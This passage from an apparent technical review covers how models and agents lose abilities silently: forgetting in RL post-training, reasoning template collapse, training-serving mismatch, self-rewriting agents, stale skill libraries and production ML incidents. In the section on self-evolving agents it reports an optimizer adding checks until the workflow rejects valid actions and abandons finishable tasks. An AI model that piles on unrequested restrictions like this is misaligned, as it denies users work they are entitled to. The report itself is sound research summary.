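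Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated the effect of this self-made curriculum. They saved the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them as ordinary training examples for fresh copies of the starting model. The copies differed only in whether they saw the answers in their original order or in random order. For each test problem, they measured the attained gain, which is the rise from the initial success rate to the best one so far, and the unrecovered loss, which is the fall from that best rate to the current one. The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss.

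In all six combinations of model and subject, the original order produced both a larger gain and a larger loss than random order. The losses differed most for a small Llama model on programming problems. In the original order it gained 41.8 points and lost 12.4, a net gain of 29.4. In random order it gained 37.5 and lost 4.3, a net gain of 33.2. The original order ended with lower accuracy in four of the six cases.

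Live training cannot use random order, because that would require answers the model has not yet produced. It can mix in earlier successes, which is a form of rehearsal. In the ordered experiment, this reduced forgetting in all six cases, though final accuracy rose in three and fell in three. In live reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues report less forgetting, with final accuracy about as good or better.

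A model can also lose abilities unrelated to the problems it is trained on. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read text and images, each on a single new subject. Accuracy on a test of counting objects in pictures fell by up to 67% relative to the original model. Science and reasoning scores improved in the same runs, so the average over all tests barely moved. They propose reporting the average of the k worst changes, for every k from one to the number of tests, as a curve that starts with the largest loss.

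One remedy, an unusual variant of rehearsal, penalizes changes in the model's predictions on strings of random tokens, which have no connection to any skill. Across nine combinations of subject and model size, the worst loss with this penalty ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%, whereas every competing method lost at least 36% on some test. If the result holds elsewhere, engineers would not need to guess in advance which abilities are at risk. According to the accompanying theory, however, random text cannot protect abilities that closely resemble the new subject, so those require real examples.

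These findings seem to contradict a common view that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, but that view is partly right. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on science questions in one three-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model the new task faster but disrupted more of its internal circuits and caused more forgetting. Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting overall and still ruin one particular ability.

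Some developers already use rehearsal routinely. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, was trained further on a mixture of new data, its original training data and text that the unmodified model generated. A company that adapts a model whose training data are secret can use only the generated text for rehearsal.

### Reasoning that stops depending on the input

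Most language-model agents write out some reasoning before they act. Training can make this reasoning unrelated to the task even while its wording stays varied. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. The office agent, for example, might keep writing versions of "I should check the table and confirm the units" regardless of which report it was working on.

The study separates two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory:

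H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The entropy H(Z) measures the total variety of the reasoning Z. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input X is the same, and the mutual information I(X; Z) is the part that depends on the input. Suppose there are four equally common puzzles and four stock paragraphs. A model that assigns each puzzle its own paragraph and always repeats it has a mutual information of two bits and a conditional entropy of zero. A model that picks a paragraph at random, whatever the puzzle, has a mutual information of zero and a conditional entropy of two bits. Total entropy is two bits in both cases, and a monitor that tracks conditional entropy would rate the second model as healthier.

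Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. For each piece of reasoning in a training batch, they compute its probability under the model after each prompt in the batch, then check whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. The share of correct matches is close to 100% if reasoning is specific to its input and falls to chance (one in 64 for a batch of 64 prompts) under complete collapse.

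In runs on games, mathematics and other tasks, mainly with a three-billion-parameter model, this share fell well before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across many runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

A correlation of 0.39 is useful but moderate, and one of the study's own tests didn't fit the pattern. When the researchers trained only on the best and worst attempts at each Sokoban puzzle, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A fall in the score is a reason to read some of the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the agent has got worse.

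The proposed cause is similar to the one for forgotten problems. When all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, the task gives the model little to learn from. Other terms in the training objective, such as those that keep the model close to its starting point or encourage variety, still push it in the same way whatever the input. Wang and colleagues therefore update the model only on the prompts whose rewards vary most between attempts. With PPO, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The average improved in all 11 combinations of algorithm, model and input type, though some individual tasks got worse.

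This filter drops a prompt when every attempt succeeds, because the rewards don't vary. It therefore doesn't prevent forgetting on solved problems, and an engineer who wants to preserve those skills still needs rehearsal.

### When training and serving software disagree

A policy can also collapse because of rounding errors. Large training runs use a serving engine to generate responses quickly and a separate training engine to calculate the weight updates. Both load the same weights and should assign the same probability to each token, the unit of text that the model produces. The probabilities differ slightly because the engines add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

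The training and serving engines assign nearly the same probability to most tokens, but for a few tokens the two probabilities differ by a factor of almost three. Engineers had long suspected that such gaps make training unstable, but other possible causes were always present. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) separates the effect of the gaps from these other causes by using VeXact, a serving engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit.

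The clearest comparison trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once with a standard serving engine and once with VeXact. The standard run improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on a separate set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the competition problems. Since only the serving engine differed, the mismatch must have caused the collapse. A much smaller model showed the same pattern with several random seeds, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics.

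The usual monitors did not detect the start of the decline. In one run with the smaller model, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 during the first 650 steps, while the standard estimates of how far each update had moved the policy were almost the same as in the healthy run. These estimates average over many tokens, so they can hide small errors that all bias learning in the same direction. Discarding responses with a large accumulated mismatch and limiting the influence of individual tokens together brought training close to the VeXact result.

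Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch grew during training, along with the noise in the updates. When it surged near step 300, accuracy collapsed. Most of the corrections they tried only postponed the collapse. Cutting the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) to a tenth kept the mismatch small but slowed learning from the start.

A surge in response length may signal when to cut the learning rate. In two models from one family, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, long before the collapse. Halving the learning rate in stages after this surge kept both models stable. The early warning also gives engineers time to choose an earlier checkpoint for a rollback. However, longer responses can mean that a model is learning to reason at greater length, so the signal needs testing on other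 models.

### Which components can forget in this way

The office agent's model weights are frozen while it works, so a month of requests or a dozen new skill folders cannot change them. If its extraction skill stops working, the cause must be elsewhere, such as a new skill's description, an edited prompt or a changed serving engine. Rehearsal losses and measures of feature rank do not help with such faults.

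Any component that someone continues to train can lose a skill this way. The model's vendor may train the next version further before releasing it, and the company may retrain its document-search model on recent requests. If few of those requests involve scanned reports, the search model can get worse at finding them for the same reason that the game-playing agent lost its skill in Room 7.

Training only a small set of added weights does not reliably prevent a model from losing earlier skills. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting (2026)* cites evidence that LoRA, the best-known method of this kind, still degrades earlier abilities, sometimes about as much as training the whole model. The damage is easier to undo, though, if the added weights remain separate, because engineers can detach them.

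The soft prompts in the previous section lost skills in the same way when they were retrained. The examples of the original task that protected them were a form of rehearsal. Agents with frozen weights can still learn by rewriting their own instructions and notes. If they lose a skill this way, the loss is in text that people can read.

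## Do agents that rewrite their own skills and memory keep their earlier abilities?

An agent that edits its own instructions, skills or notes can damage its earlier abilities, just as further training can damage a model's. It is harder to establish how much damage occurs, because few experiments test the same agent on the same old tasks before and after it changes itself.

### Four parts an agent can rewrite

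Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, study four parts that an agent can change by itself: its workflow (the prompts and steps it follows), its skills, its model's weights and its memory. They adapt each part to new tasks and look for a decline on old ones, which they call capability erosion. Let R_t be the changeable part after stage t, and let L_<t(R) be the weighted average loss on all earlier kinds of task. Erosion occurs at stage t if

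L_<t(R_t) > L_<t(R_{t−1})

Measuring erosion therefore takes a score from before the update and one from after it.

The workflow experiment used τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model sorted the tasks into simple and complex ones. The team built a starting workflow on the simple tasks. An optimizer model then rewrote it in up to three rounds, responding to failures on a fifth of the complex tasks. In a second version, the optimizer also received a summary of the starting workflow's aims, output rules and ways of avoiding failure, to discourage it from disrupting them. The table gives average success across the three services after the rewriting.

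| Model and tasks | Ordinary rewriting | With preservation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, simple | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.1, complex | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, simple | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 nano, complex | 22.8% | 26.7% |

The paper's text and tables don't give the starting workflow's score on the simple tasks, so these results don't show how much either version lost. If the starting workflow solved 60% of them, ordinary rewriting with GPT-5.1 lowered the score by 18 points, and preservation prevented 11 points of that loss. If it solved 42%, ordinary rewriting caused no loss, and the version with preservation improved by 11 points.

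The team also measured the difference on only 68 simple tasks and evaluated each final workflow once. With GPT-5.1, the percentages correspond to 27 successes after ordinary rewriting and 35 with preservation. Two equally good workflows could differ by that much as often as one time in five.

Preservation raised the scores on complex tasks too, so the agent was not simply trading old abilities for new ones. Yu and colleagues found that the optimizer kept adding checks after failures. The workflow became so cautious that it could reject valid but slightly unusual actions and give up on tasks it could have finished, which would hurt its performance on old and new tasks alike.

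The memory experiment does include a score from before the update. Agents collected notes on three kinds of mathematics problem, then on geometry. Their average accuracy on the first three subjects fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, or to 83.3% if the system protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful. The loss was small, but the agents had trained on only 30 problems per subject.

For skills and model weights, the tables give only final scores. The skill library held up to 30 entries and dropped the least-used ones as the agent moved from algebra to geometry to number theory. Preservation improved the final scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points. The largest improvements were in number theory, which came last, so the agent had no time to forget it. In the weights experiment, an EWC-type penalty (described in the previous section) improved scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

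### A formula for the damage

Yu and colleagues also derive how much a small update should hurt. Suppose R is already as good as small changes can make it for the old tasks. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let the update be a step of size η in the opposite direction. The slope of the old loss is zero at this point, so the damage depends on its curvature, which a matrix H (the Hessian) records:

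added loss on old tasks ≈ (η²/2) · gᵀHg

Suppose an agent has two adjustable numbers, the old loss has curvature H = diag(10, 0), and the step size is η = 0.1. The old loss then curves sharply along the first number and is flat along the second. An update with g = (1, 1) gives gᵀHg = 10, so the added loss is (0.01/2) × 10 = 0.05. An update with g = (0, 1) adds no loss. Both updates change the second number equally, but only the first update changes the number the old tasks depend on. Doubling the step size would quadruple the first update's added loss to 0.2.

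Under the paper's assumptions, the upper limit on the damage falls with the square of the strength of a preservation penalty such as EWC. The penalty also shrinks the update, so a very strong one prevents the agent from learning the new task.

The formula can describe model weights and soft prompts, which training changes in small steps. It can't be calculated for a written skill, because text has no gradient and an edit has no step size. Deleting the single word "not" can reverse an instruction, and dropping a skill from a full library isn't a small step either. For text, the formula is only an analogy, in which an edit is dangerous if it changes something the old tasks rely on. An engineer has to rerun those tasks to find out whether it does.

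### How repeated edits spoil a skill

*SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent that kept revising a rule for extracting numbers from documents. Each edit made sense for the case that prompted it, but the agent could not see which earlier cases had shaped the rule, so the rule drifted towards the latest case. *SKILL-KD* addressed this by linking rules to the traces behind them. A second agent followed the links and separated two rules that the edits had merged: leave out units that the question already specifies, and keep currency symbols that appear in the document. In other edit histories, the library filled up with incidental details, or a revision overwrote a useful skill. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each fault is.

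*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, reports scores from before and after a revision to a system called DynaHarness. The revision took a routine for putting objects into a microwave and applied it to every other fixture. It passed its own test, but in the next full evaluation the robot lost 79 successes on tasks that involved placing an object on a stove. Undoing the revision restored them, which is strong evidence that it had caused the loss.

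The survey also covers an experiment in which one agent repeatedly revised another agent's harness. When the researchers accepted every revision, success on the training tasks rose from 42% to 47% and then fell to 34% by the eighth round. When they kept only revisions that beat the current version, success on held-out tasks rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds.

### A robot that passed its tests for 123 rounds

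Testing every change does not guarantee progress. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, describes coding agents that wrote and revised the skills of a simulated kitchen robot. The robot's main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps. Each change had to fix a recorded failure and then pass a comparison with the old version on new scenes. Li and colleagues report that the system accepted 57 of 847 proposed changes and that the robot failed the fridge task in all 486 attempts.

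One skill clearly decayed. In round 36, the agents produced a fix for finding the top shelf that passed every test and worked well in use, but the robot began choosing the wrong shelf again after the task programs and its viewpoints changed. The robot's vision models could find shelves but not identify the top one, so the agents had written geometric rules to do that. The skill eventually contained 33 thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code, fitted to two recorded situations. Tests on those situations could not show that the rules failed from other viewpoints.

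Other improvements were real but had no visible effect, because few runs reached the step they improved. If a change raises the success rate of step j by Δp_j, the success rate of the whole task rises by

ΔS = (chance of reaching step j) × Δp_j × (chance of finishing after step j)

Suppose 5% of runs reach the grasping step and 10% of those that get past it finish the task. Improving grasping by 20 percentage points then raises task success by only 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001, or a tenth of a point. In round 118, the robot's grasping improved in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but it completed no tasks in the next five rounds. A 20-point drop in grasping would likewise lower task success by only a tenth of a point, so it would be hard to detect from task success alone.

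The system's memory also held the agents back. When an agent asked for a new vision model, the harness often misclassified the request as a code change, tested it as code and recorded a failed attempt. An agent that later read this record assumed the request was already on file and did not repeat it. Wang solved this by recording whether each idea had been tested and rejected, could not be tested, or had never been tried.

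This was one long run without a control group. Wang changed the underlying model or its settings twice, and people made 113 repairs to the harness, so we can't tell how much each problem contributed to the failure.

### Skills that nobody checks again

In many libraries, skills are tested only when they are added. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes coding agents that learn robot skills by repairing failed programs. An agent proposes a successful repair as a skill, and a fresh agent then attempts the original task with it and marks each entry as sound, defective or untested. According to Li and colleagues, this check happens only once, and *ASPIRE* acknowledges that entries may become stale or misleading as the library grows. Neither ASPIRE nor Voyager, an earlier agent that collected skills in the game Minecraft, has a procedure for removing skills.

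ASPIRE's library was still useful overall. On ten long tasks that the agents had not practised, average success rose from 4.7% with an empty library to 30.5% with skills from 90 other tasks. But on a variant of one task, turning on a stove and placing a coffee pot on it, success fell from 68% with skills from 50 tasks to 26% with skills from 90. The survey chose this task because success fell, so chance may account for part of the drop. If the added skills misled the agent, retesting each old skill alone would not show it.

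Some newer systems keep checking skills after admitting them. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reruns each specialised skill on fixed tasks and compares its success rate with the rate at admission. If the rate stays too low, it retires the skill and keeps it as a draft for later revision. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) instead relies on records of actual use and demotes a skill after sustained poor performance. It ranks skills by a Wilson bound, a conservative estimate of the success rate that allows for small samples. With the usual 95% lower bound, a skill that succeeded in all three of its uses scores 44%, and one that succeeded in 90 of 100 scores 83%.

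Unlike fixed tasks, usage records reflect changes in the inputs, but a sound skill can look worse in these records when users start making harder requests.

### Stale skills

A skill can also go wrong when the tool or code it describes changes but its text isn't updated. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent staleness. The agent can still find and load the skill, and nothing marks its instructions as out of date.

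An agent could notice the change by reading the current source code, but skills are attractive because they save that work. In a test on ten software projects, GPT-5.4 scored 8.68 out of 10 with skills alone, using about a fifth as many tokens as it did with the source code alone, where it scored 8.64.

Duan and colleagues then tested whether agents can keep such skills up to date. They chose 105 software releases from 57 projects and gave each agent the old skills and the official record of the code changes. The agent had to revise or delete the obsolete lines and leave the rest alone. The median release made 92 lines obsolete. The score, F1, combines the share of obsolete lines that the agent changed (recall) with the share of its changes that affected obsolete lines (precision). For example, if 100 lines are obsolete and an agent changes 70 of them, along with 30 lines it should have kept,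 it scores 70%.

The six models scored between 29.9% and 69.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest, and they failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the stale lines, but only 55.7% of its changes were to stale lines. MiniMax-M2.5 was more precise, with 74.9% of its changes made to stale lines, but it changed only 22.6% of the stale lines. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the models which files needed changes raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty. Newer models may do better. The team selected releases that made skills stale, so the benchmark does not measure how often releases do this. It also doesn't test whether agents perform better with the revised skills.

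*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which detects stale skills by extracting the assumptions each skill makes about its environment and testing only those. A skill might mention a version number as a requirement or only as an example, and a monitor that flags every changed value can't tell the difference. Simple probes of that kind produced 40% false positives, whereas SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases without harmful changes. With the best model, it detected 76% of known problems, and all its alarms were correct. By a conservative count, at least 86% of the problems it reported in 49 real skills were genuine.

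### Maintaining a whole library

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) proposes regular maintenance of the whole skill library. It gives each skill a five-part contract: the conditions it needs, the operation it performs, the output it produces, a check on that output and the skill's known failure modes. For example, the office agent's extraction skill might need a readable report, produce a figure with a currency and check that the figure appears in the report. The system uses these contracts and logs of past runs to find skills that are rarely useful, duplicated, incompatible with neighbouring skills, prone to failure or missing a check. It then merges, repairs or retires those skills, adds missing checks, or inserts a converter between two skills.

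On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, an agent with SkillOps planned 79.5% of tasks correctly using a library of 200 skills. The best competitor, a planner based on GPT-4o-mini, planned 70.6% correctly. Part of this lead came from giving SkillOps the correct task details, such as which object to move. In a separate check, the planner also reached 79.5% when it received those details. Without them, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the planner 70.8%.

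SkillOps also includes its own planner, so these scores do not isolate the benefit of maintenance. In a better test, seven other agents used the cleaned library with no other changes, and their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points.

Song and colleagues also enlarged the library to 2,000 skills while raising the share of degraded ones from 15% to 90%. SkillOps stayed at about 80%, but most of the other agents also lost little. The GPT-4o-mini planner, working without the task details, fell from 51.0% to 49.4%. An agent that chose skills mainly by text similarity fell the most, from 43.4% to 35.9%.

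The degraded skills in this test were damaged copies of real ones, and the repair step restores missing material from a matching copy when it can find one. A real skill that becomes outdated after a software release may have no intact copy in the library.

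## How have production machine-learning systems got worse without raising an alarm?

Companies ran systems with many learned parts well before language-model agents existed, and their engineers documented how these systems decay. A typical system ranks search results, forecasts demand or filters spam. Its pipeline is a chain of programs that collects records, turns them into features (the input values a model uses), retrains the model and delivers it to the servers that answer live requests. A fault anywhere in the chain can make the answers worse while every program keeps running.

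Such faults are especially hard to see when the right answer arrives late, according to the Stanford lecture notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022). Bank customers typically have one to three months to dispute a charge, so a fraud model can miss fraud for that long before anyone can count the misses.

The notes also describe a company that bought a model to forecast grocery demand. A year later, some items were expiring on the shelves and others were running out. The inventory staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the model became too bad to use. Their corrections probably hid part of the decline.

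### Outages in one Google pipeline

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to review outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning and whether it arose because the system was distributed across many machines.

*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* reports that 60 of the 96 outages in the review (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. In typical cases, the program that schedules the pipeline's jobs made a mistake, or another program joined data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon's *Demystifying ML in Production* describes 30% of the causes in the same review as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". Both accounts attribute a minority of the outages to machine learning, but the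 first leaves 37.5% for it, so they probably treat borderline cases differently.

*Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists what triggered outages across Google's services between 2010 and 2017, using thousands of the reviews that Google engineers write after an incident. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31% and changes in user behaviour 9%. About two-thirds therefore began when someone released a change. These figures can't be compared directly with the 60 out of 96, because a trigger is not the same as an underlying cause.

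The pipeline review is also weaker evidence about silent regressions than about outages, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed, and people notice a stalled job more easily than a slightly worse ranking. Faults specific to machine learning could be more common among unrecorded incidents than among recorded ones.

Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, a talk on site reliability engineering, suggests instead that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, scarce computing resources or serving configuration. This is a practitioner's judgement from experience. Underwood gives no count, and is one of the two people who conducted the review. Underwood also describes as "unsolved" whether the model's developers or the engineers who keep the system running should handle quality problems.

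### A shop with nothing wrong in its model

In *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood (2021) describes an outage at YarnIt, a fictional online shop for knitting supplies that uses machine learning to rank search results and suggest products. Underwood based the story on a real outage and changed the details to protect those involved.

Support staff pass on several days of complaints about "weird" search results, and finance staff report that revenue is down but can't say where. No automatic alert has gone off. The engineers find that the model's configuration is stable, it has trained on recent data, the servers show no errors, and the features match between training and live use.

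They then compare 100,000 customer searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. The warm weather has shifted demand towards lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier of light yarn has almost none left. Restoring last month's model would not have helped, because the model can't recommend products the shop doesn't have, so it suggests odd substitutes and sales fall.

Underwood concludes that model quality is hard to monitor and that "many incidents are detected first in public", but doesn't say how many. An O'Reilly textbook on reliable machine learning, which also uses the fictional shop YarnIt, calls model quality the hardest thing to monitor. One reason is that no clear line separates a quality problem from an ordinary chance to improve the model. If YarnIt's suggestions lead to a sale 4% of the time, an engineer can't tell from that number alone whether something has broken.

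Engineers can also mistake internal errors for changes in customers' behaviour. According to the Stanford notes, many of the apparent changes on a monitoring screen come from errors such as a bug in the data pipeline or the wrong version of a model.

### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of why engineers can't safely change one part of a machine-learning system in isolation. A programmer can replace an ordinary software module with any other that meets the same specification. But people use machine learning precisely when they can't write down the behaviour they want, so other parts of the system come to depend on whatever the model happens to do.

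The first problem is entanglement. The weight a model learns to give each input depends on all the others, so changing one input can alter the role of the rest. Sculley and colleagues summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Models can also become entangled when a system combines their outputs, so that improving one model can make the system worse. Suppose three spam filters classify 100 messages by majority vote. Filter A is wrong about messages 1 to 10, B about 11 to 20, and C about 21 to 30. The other two filters always outvote the mistaken one, so the system makes no errors. Engineers then improve A so that it is wrong only about messages 11 to 15, which B also gets wrong. A now makes half as many errors, but A and B outvote C on those five messages, so the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 95%.

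A correction cascade begins when a team adapts an existing model to a related problem by training a second model to adjust its output. For example, a company might have a model that predicts delivery times by car. Its predictions are 10 minutes too short for bicycles, so another team trains a second model to add 10 minutes. After an update, the first model is only 4 minutes short for bicycles, but the second model still adds 10, so the final prediction is 6 minutes too long. If several teams stack corrections, they can reach a point where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

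Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. A marketing team might read a fraud model's scores from a shared log and stop sending offers to customers who score above 0.8. If the fraud team later rescales the scores and adjusts its own threshold to match, fraud detection works as before, but the marketing team, which nobody knew to warn, starts excluding the wrong customers. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access so that such users have to identify themselves.

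They present these problems as lessons from experience and don't measure their frequency. In the delivery example, retraining the second model would remove the error, so engineers might hope that an improvement is safe if they retrain everything that depends on it.

### When a better model makes the system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that improving an upstream model v can worsen a downstream model w that uses its output, even after w is retrained. Engineers replace v with v′, which does better on v's own test, and retrain w on the new output. If the retrained w does worse than the original, the change is a self-defeating improvement.

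The study divides the downstream model's error into three parts. Let L(w, v) be the expected loss on the downstream task when w receives v's output, and let L\* be the lowest loss that any system could achieve. Let w† be the best conceivable downstream model for v's output, and w_H the best one of the type the engineers have chosen, such as a linear classifier. Then

L(w, v) − L\* = [L(w†, v) − L\*] + [L(w_H, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w_H, v)]

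The first bracket is the upstream error, the loss that remains because v does not supply everything the task needs. It can grow if v′ discards useful information. An image model, for example, might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would make its output useless to a model that relies on it to identify breeds.

The second bracket is the approximation error, which grows if the new output needs a more complex downstream model than the engineers allow. For example, a straight line may separate two classes in v's output but not in the more accurate output of v′. The third is the estimation error, which grows if the downstream model could use the new output well but has too few examples to learn how. If the three parts change from 6, 1 and 2 to 4, 1 and 5, the total error rises from 9 to 10 even though v′ supplies better information.

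When a system has two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well they complement each other. The spam filters lost accuracy for this reason, and retraining the component that combines their votes might not recover all the lost accuracy.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on the kind of system a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road, and a model estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the two pictures. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity, so near objects have large disparities. A fixed program turns the estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate models use the cloud to detect cars and pedestrians.

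The team trained the old disparity model to minimize errors in depth and the new one to minimize errors in disparity. On the disparity test, the new model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The team trained separate Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet detectors for each version. The table gives the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false detections.

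| Detector | With old disparity model | With new disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The new model's error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2 beyond that distance. Near points dominated the average, so the overall score improved. But most cars are relatively far away, so the car detectors received worse information about them. Wu and colleagues attribute this loss to upstream error.

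The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better, so poor information about these people can't explain the loss. The team suspected that noisier images of distant pedestrians in the training data had confused the detector. When they removed those pedestrians from training, Point-RCNN scored 34.20 with the new disparity model and 30.53 with the old one, while Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 with the new model and 44.10 with the old. These results support their explanation, but removing the distant pedestrians only brought Point-RCNN back to about its original score of 34.42.

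The tables give a single score for each combination, with no measure of random variation, so the drops of about one point for cars could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop of almost seven points for pedestrians. The new disparity model was also arguably better only by the measure it had been trained on. A team that checked near and far points separately would have seen the problem before retraining any detector.

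### Stale and mismatched inputs

A model can also decline because one of its inputs stops updating. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practices, describes a data table at Google Play, the company's app store, that had been out of date for six months. Refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%. According to the guide, refreshing an old table sometimes improves a product more than any new launch that quarter.

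Old values are usually still valid, so nothing crashes. A regularly retrained model also adjusts to the stale input, so its performance declines gradually. Zinkevich does not explain how the Play team found the stale table, but recommends tracking statistics on the data and occasionally inspecting it by hand.

Google later automated much of this work. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform that checks each batch of data against a schema, a list of what the data should contain. The schema can specify which features must be present, in what share of the examples, and their allowed types and values. For an app store, it might require every example to include a category from a fixed list and a whole number of impressions (how often people saw the app).

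When the data violate the schema, the platform reports the problem and suggests a response. If an unknown category is legitimate, the engineers should update the schema instead of the data. Baylor and colleagues found that people tend to switch off the checks if they raise too many false alarms or their messages are hard to understand. After Google Play adopted the platform, better analysis of data and models led to a 2% increase in app installs.

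Testing the model's accuracy can't replace these checks. If the training data accidentally include the answer the model should predict, the model will pass its test easily and then fail in live use, where the answer isn't available.

A second kind of check compares the training data with live data. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* explains that Google's servers log a sample of live inputs, and a validator matches them with the corresponding training records to find items whose values differ. Values might differ if a feature counts the clicks on a video so far and the training and serving programs fetch the count at different times.

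In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that errors in input data can cancel out any gains from better algorithms. One Google team, which used machine learning to collect customer feedback inside apps, found such an error through data validation. A text feature was in lower case in the live data but had capitals in the training data, because separate programs produced the two. The model would treat "GameCenter" and "gamecenter" as unrelated values, so it had learned nothing about the lower-case values it received in use. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved.

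Neither check would reliably have caught Google Play's stale table. Its entries probably still had the right types and permitted values, and comparing training data with live data would have shown no difference if both came from the same old table. The simplest safeguard is to record when each table last changed and raise an alert if that date is too old.

### Cloudflare's bot scores

Cloudflare (2025) documents an incident in which the same faulty input caused both a visible outage and a silent failure. The company carries web traffic for its customers' sites, and one of its models scores every request to estimate whether it comes from a person or a bot. Customers can use this score to block visitors.

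At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a program queried this database for a list of columns and used the result to write the file of features for the bot model. The query did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it returned a second set of columns with the same names as the first. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it over the limit of 200, and the company's systems sent it to every machine in the network.

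Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version crashed and returned error pages, and an automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors in customer traffic. The old version gave every request a bot score of zero without returning errors, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many human visitors. Customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing. If every customer had still been on the old version, the error pages, which were the most obvious symptom, would not have appeared.

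The company's email security product also lost access to a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. It kept processing mail but detected spam less accurately.

Finding the cause took almost three hours. Engineers were updating the database machines gradually, so the program sometimes wrote a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack, both because of this pattern and because the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to fail too. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had restored an earlier one.

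The bot model had not changed. The program that wrote its feature file resembled an undeclared consumer, because it relied on an unstated assumption about what the database would return. A schema check for duplicate feature names would have stopped the file before it reached the network. Cloudflare says it will now check the files it generates the same way it checks files from users.

### What carries over to language-model agents

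Most of this work predates language-model agents, in which companies seldom retrain the language model. Wu and colleagues found losses even after retraining every downstream detector, whereas the office agent's language model would have to use results from a better document-search tool without retraining. This may work well, since language models can read text in many layouts, but a higher score for the search tool doesn't guarantee better answers.

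Correction cascades can arise from written instructions. Suppose the office agent's extraction tool returns revenue in thousands, and someone adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to multiply by 1,000. If the tool's owner later improves it to return full amounts but the prompt stays the same, the agent may enter figures a thousand times too large.

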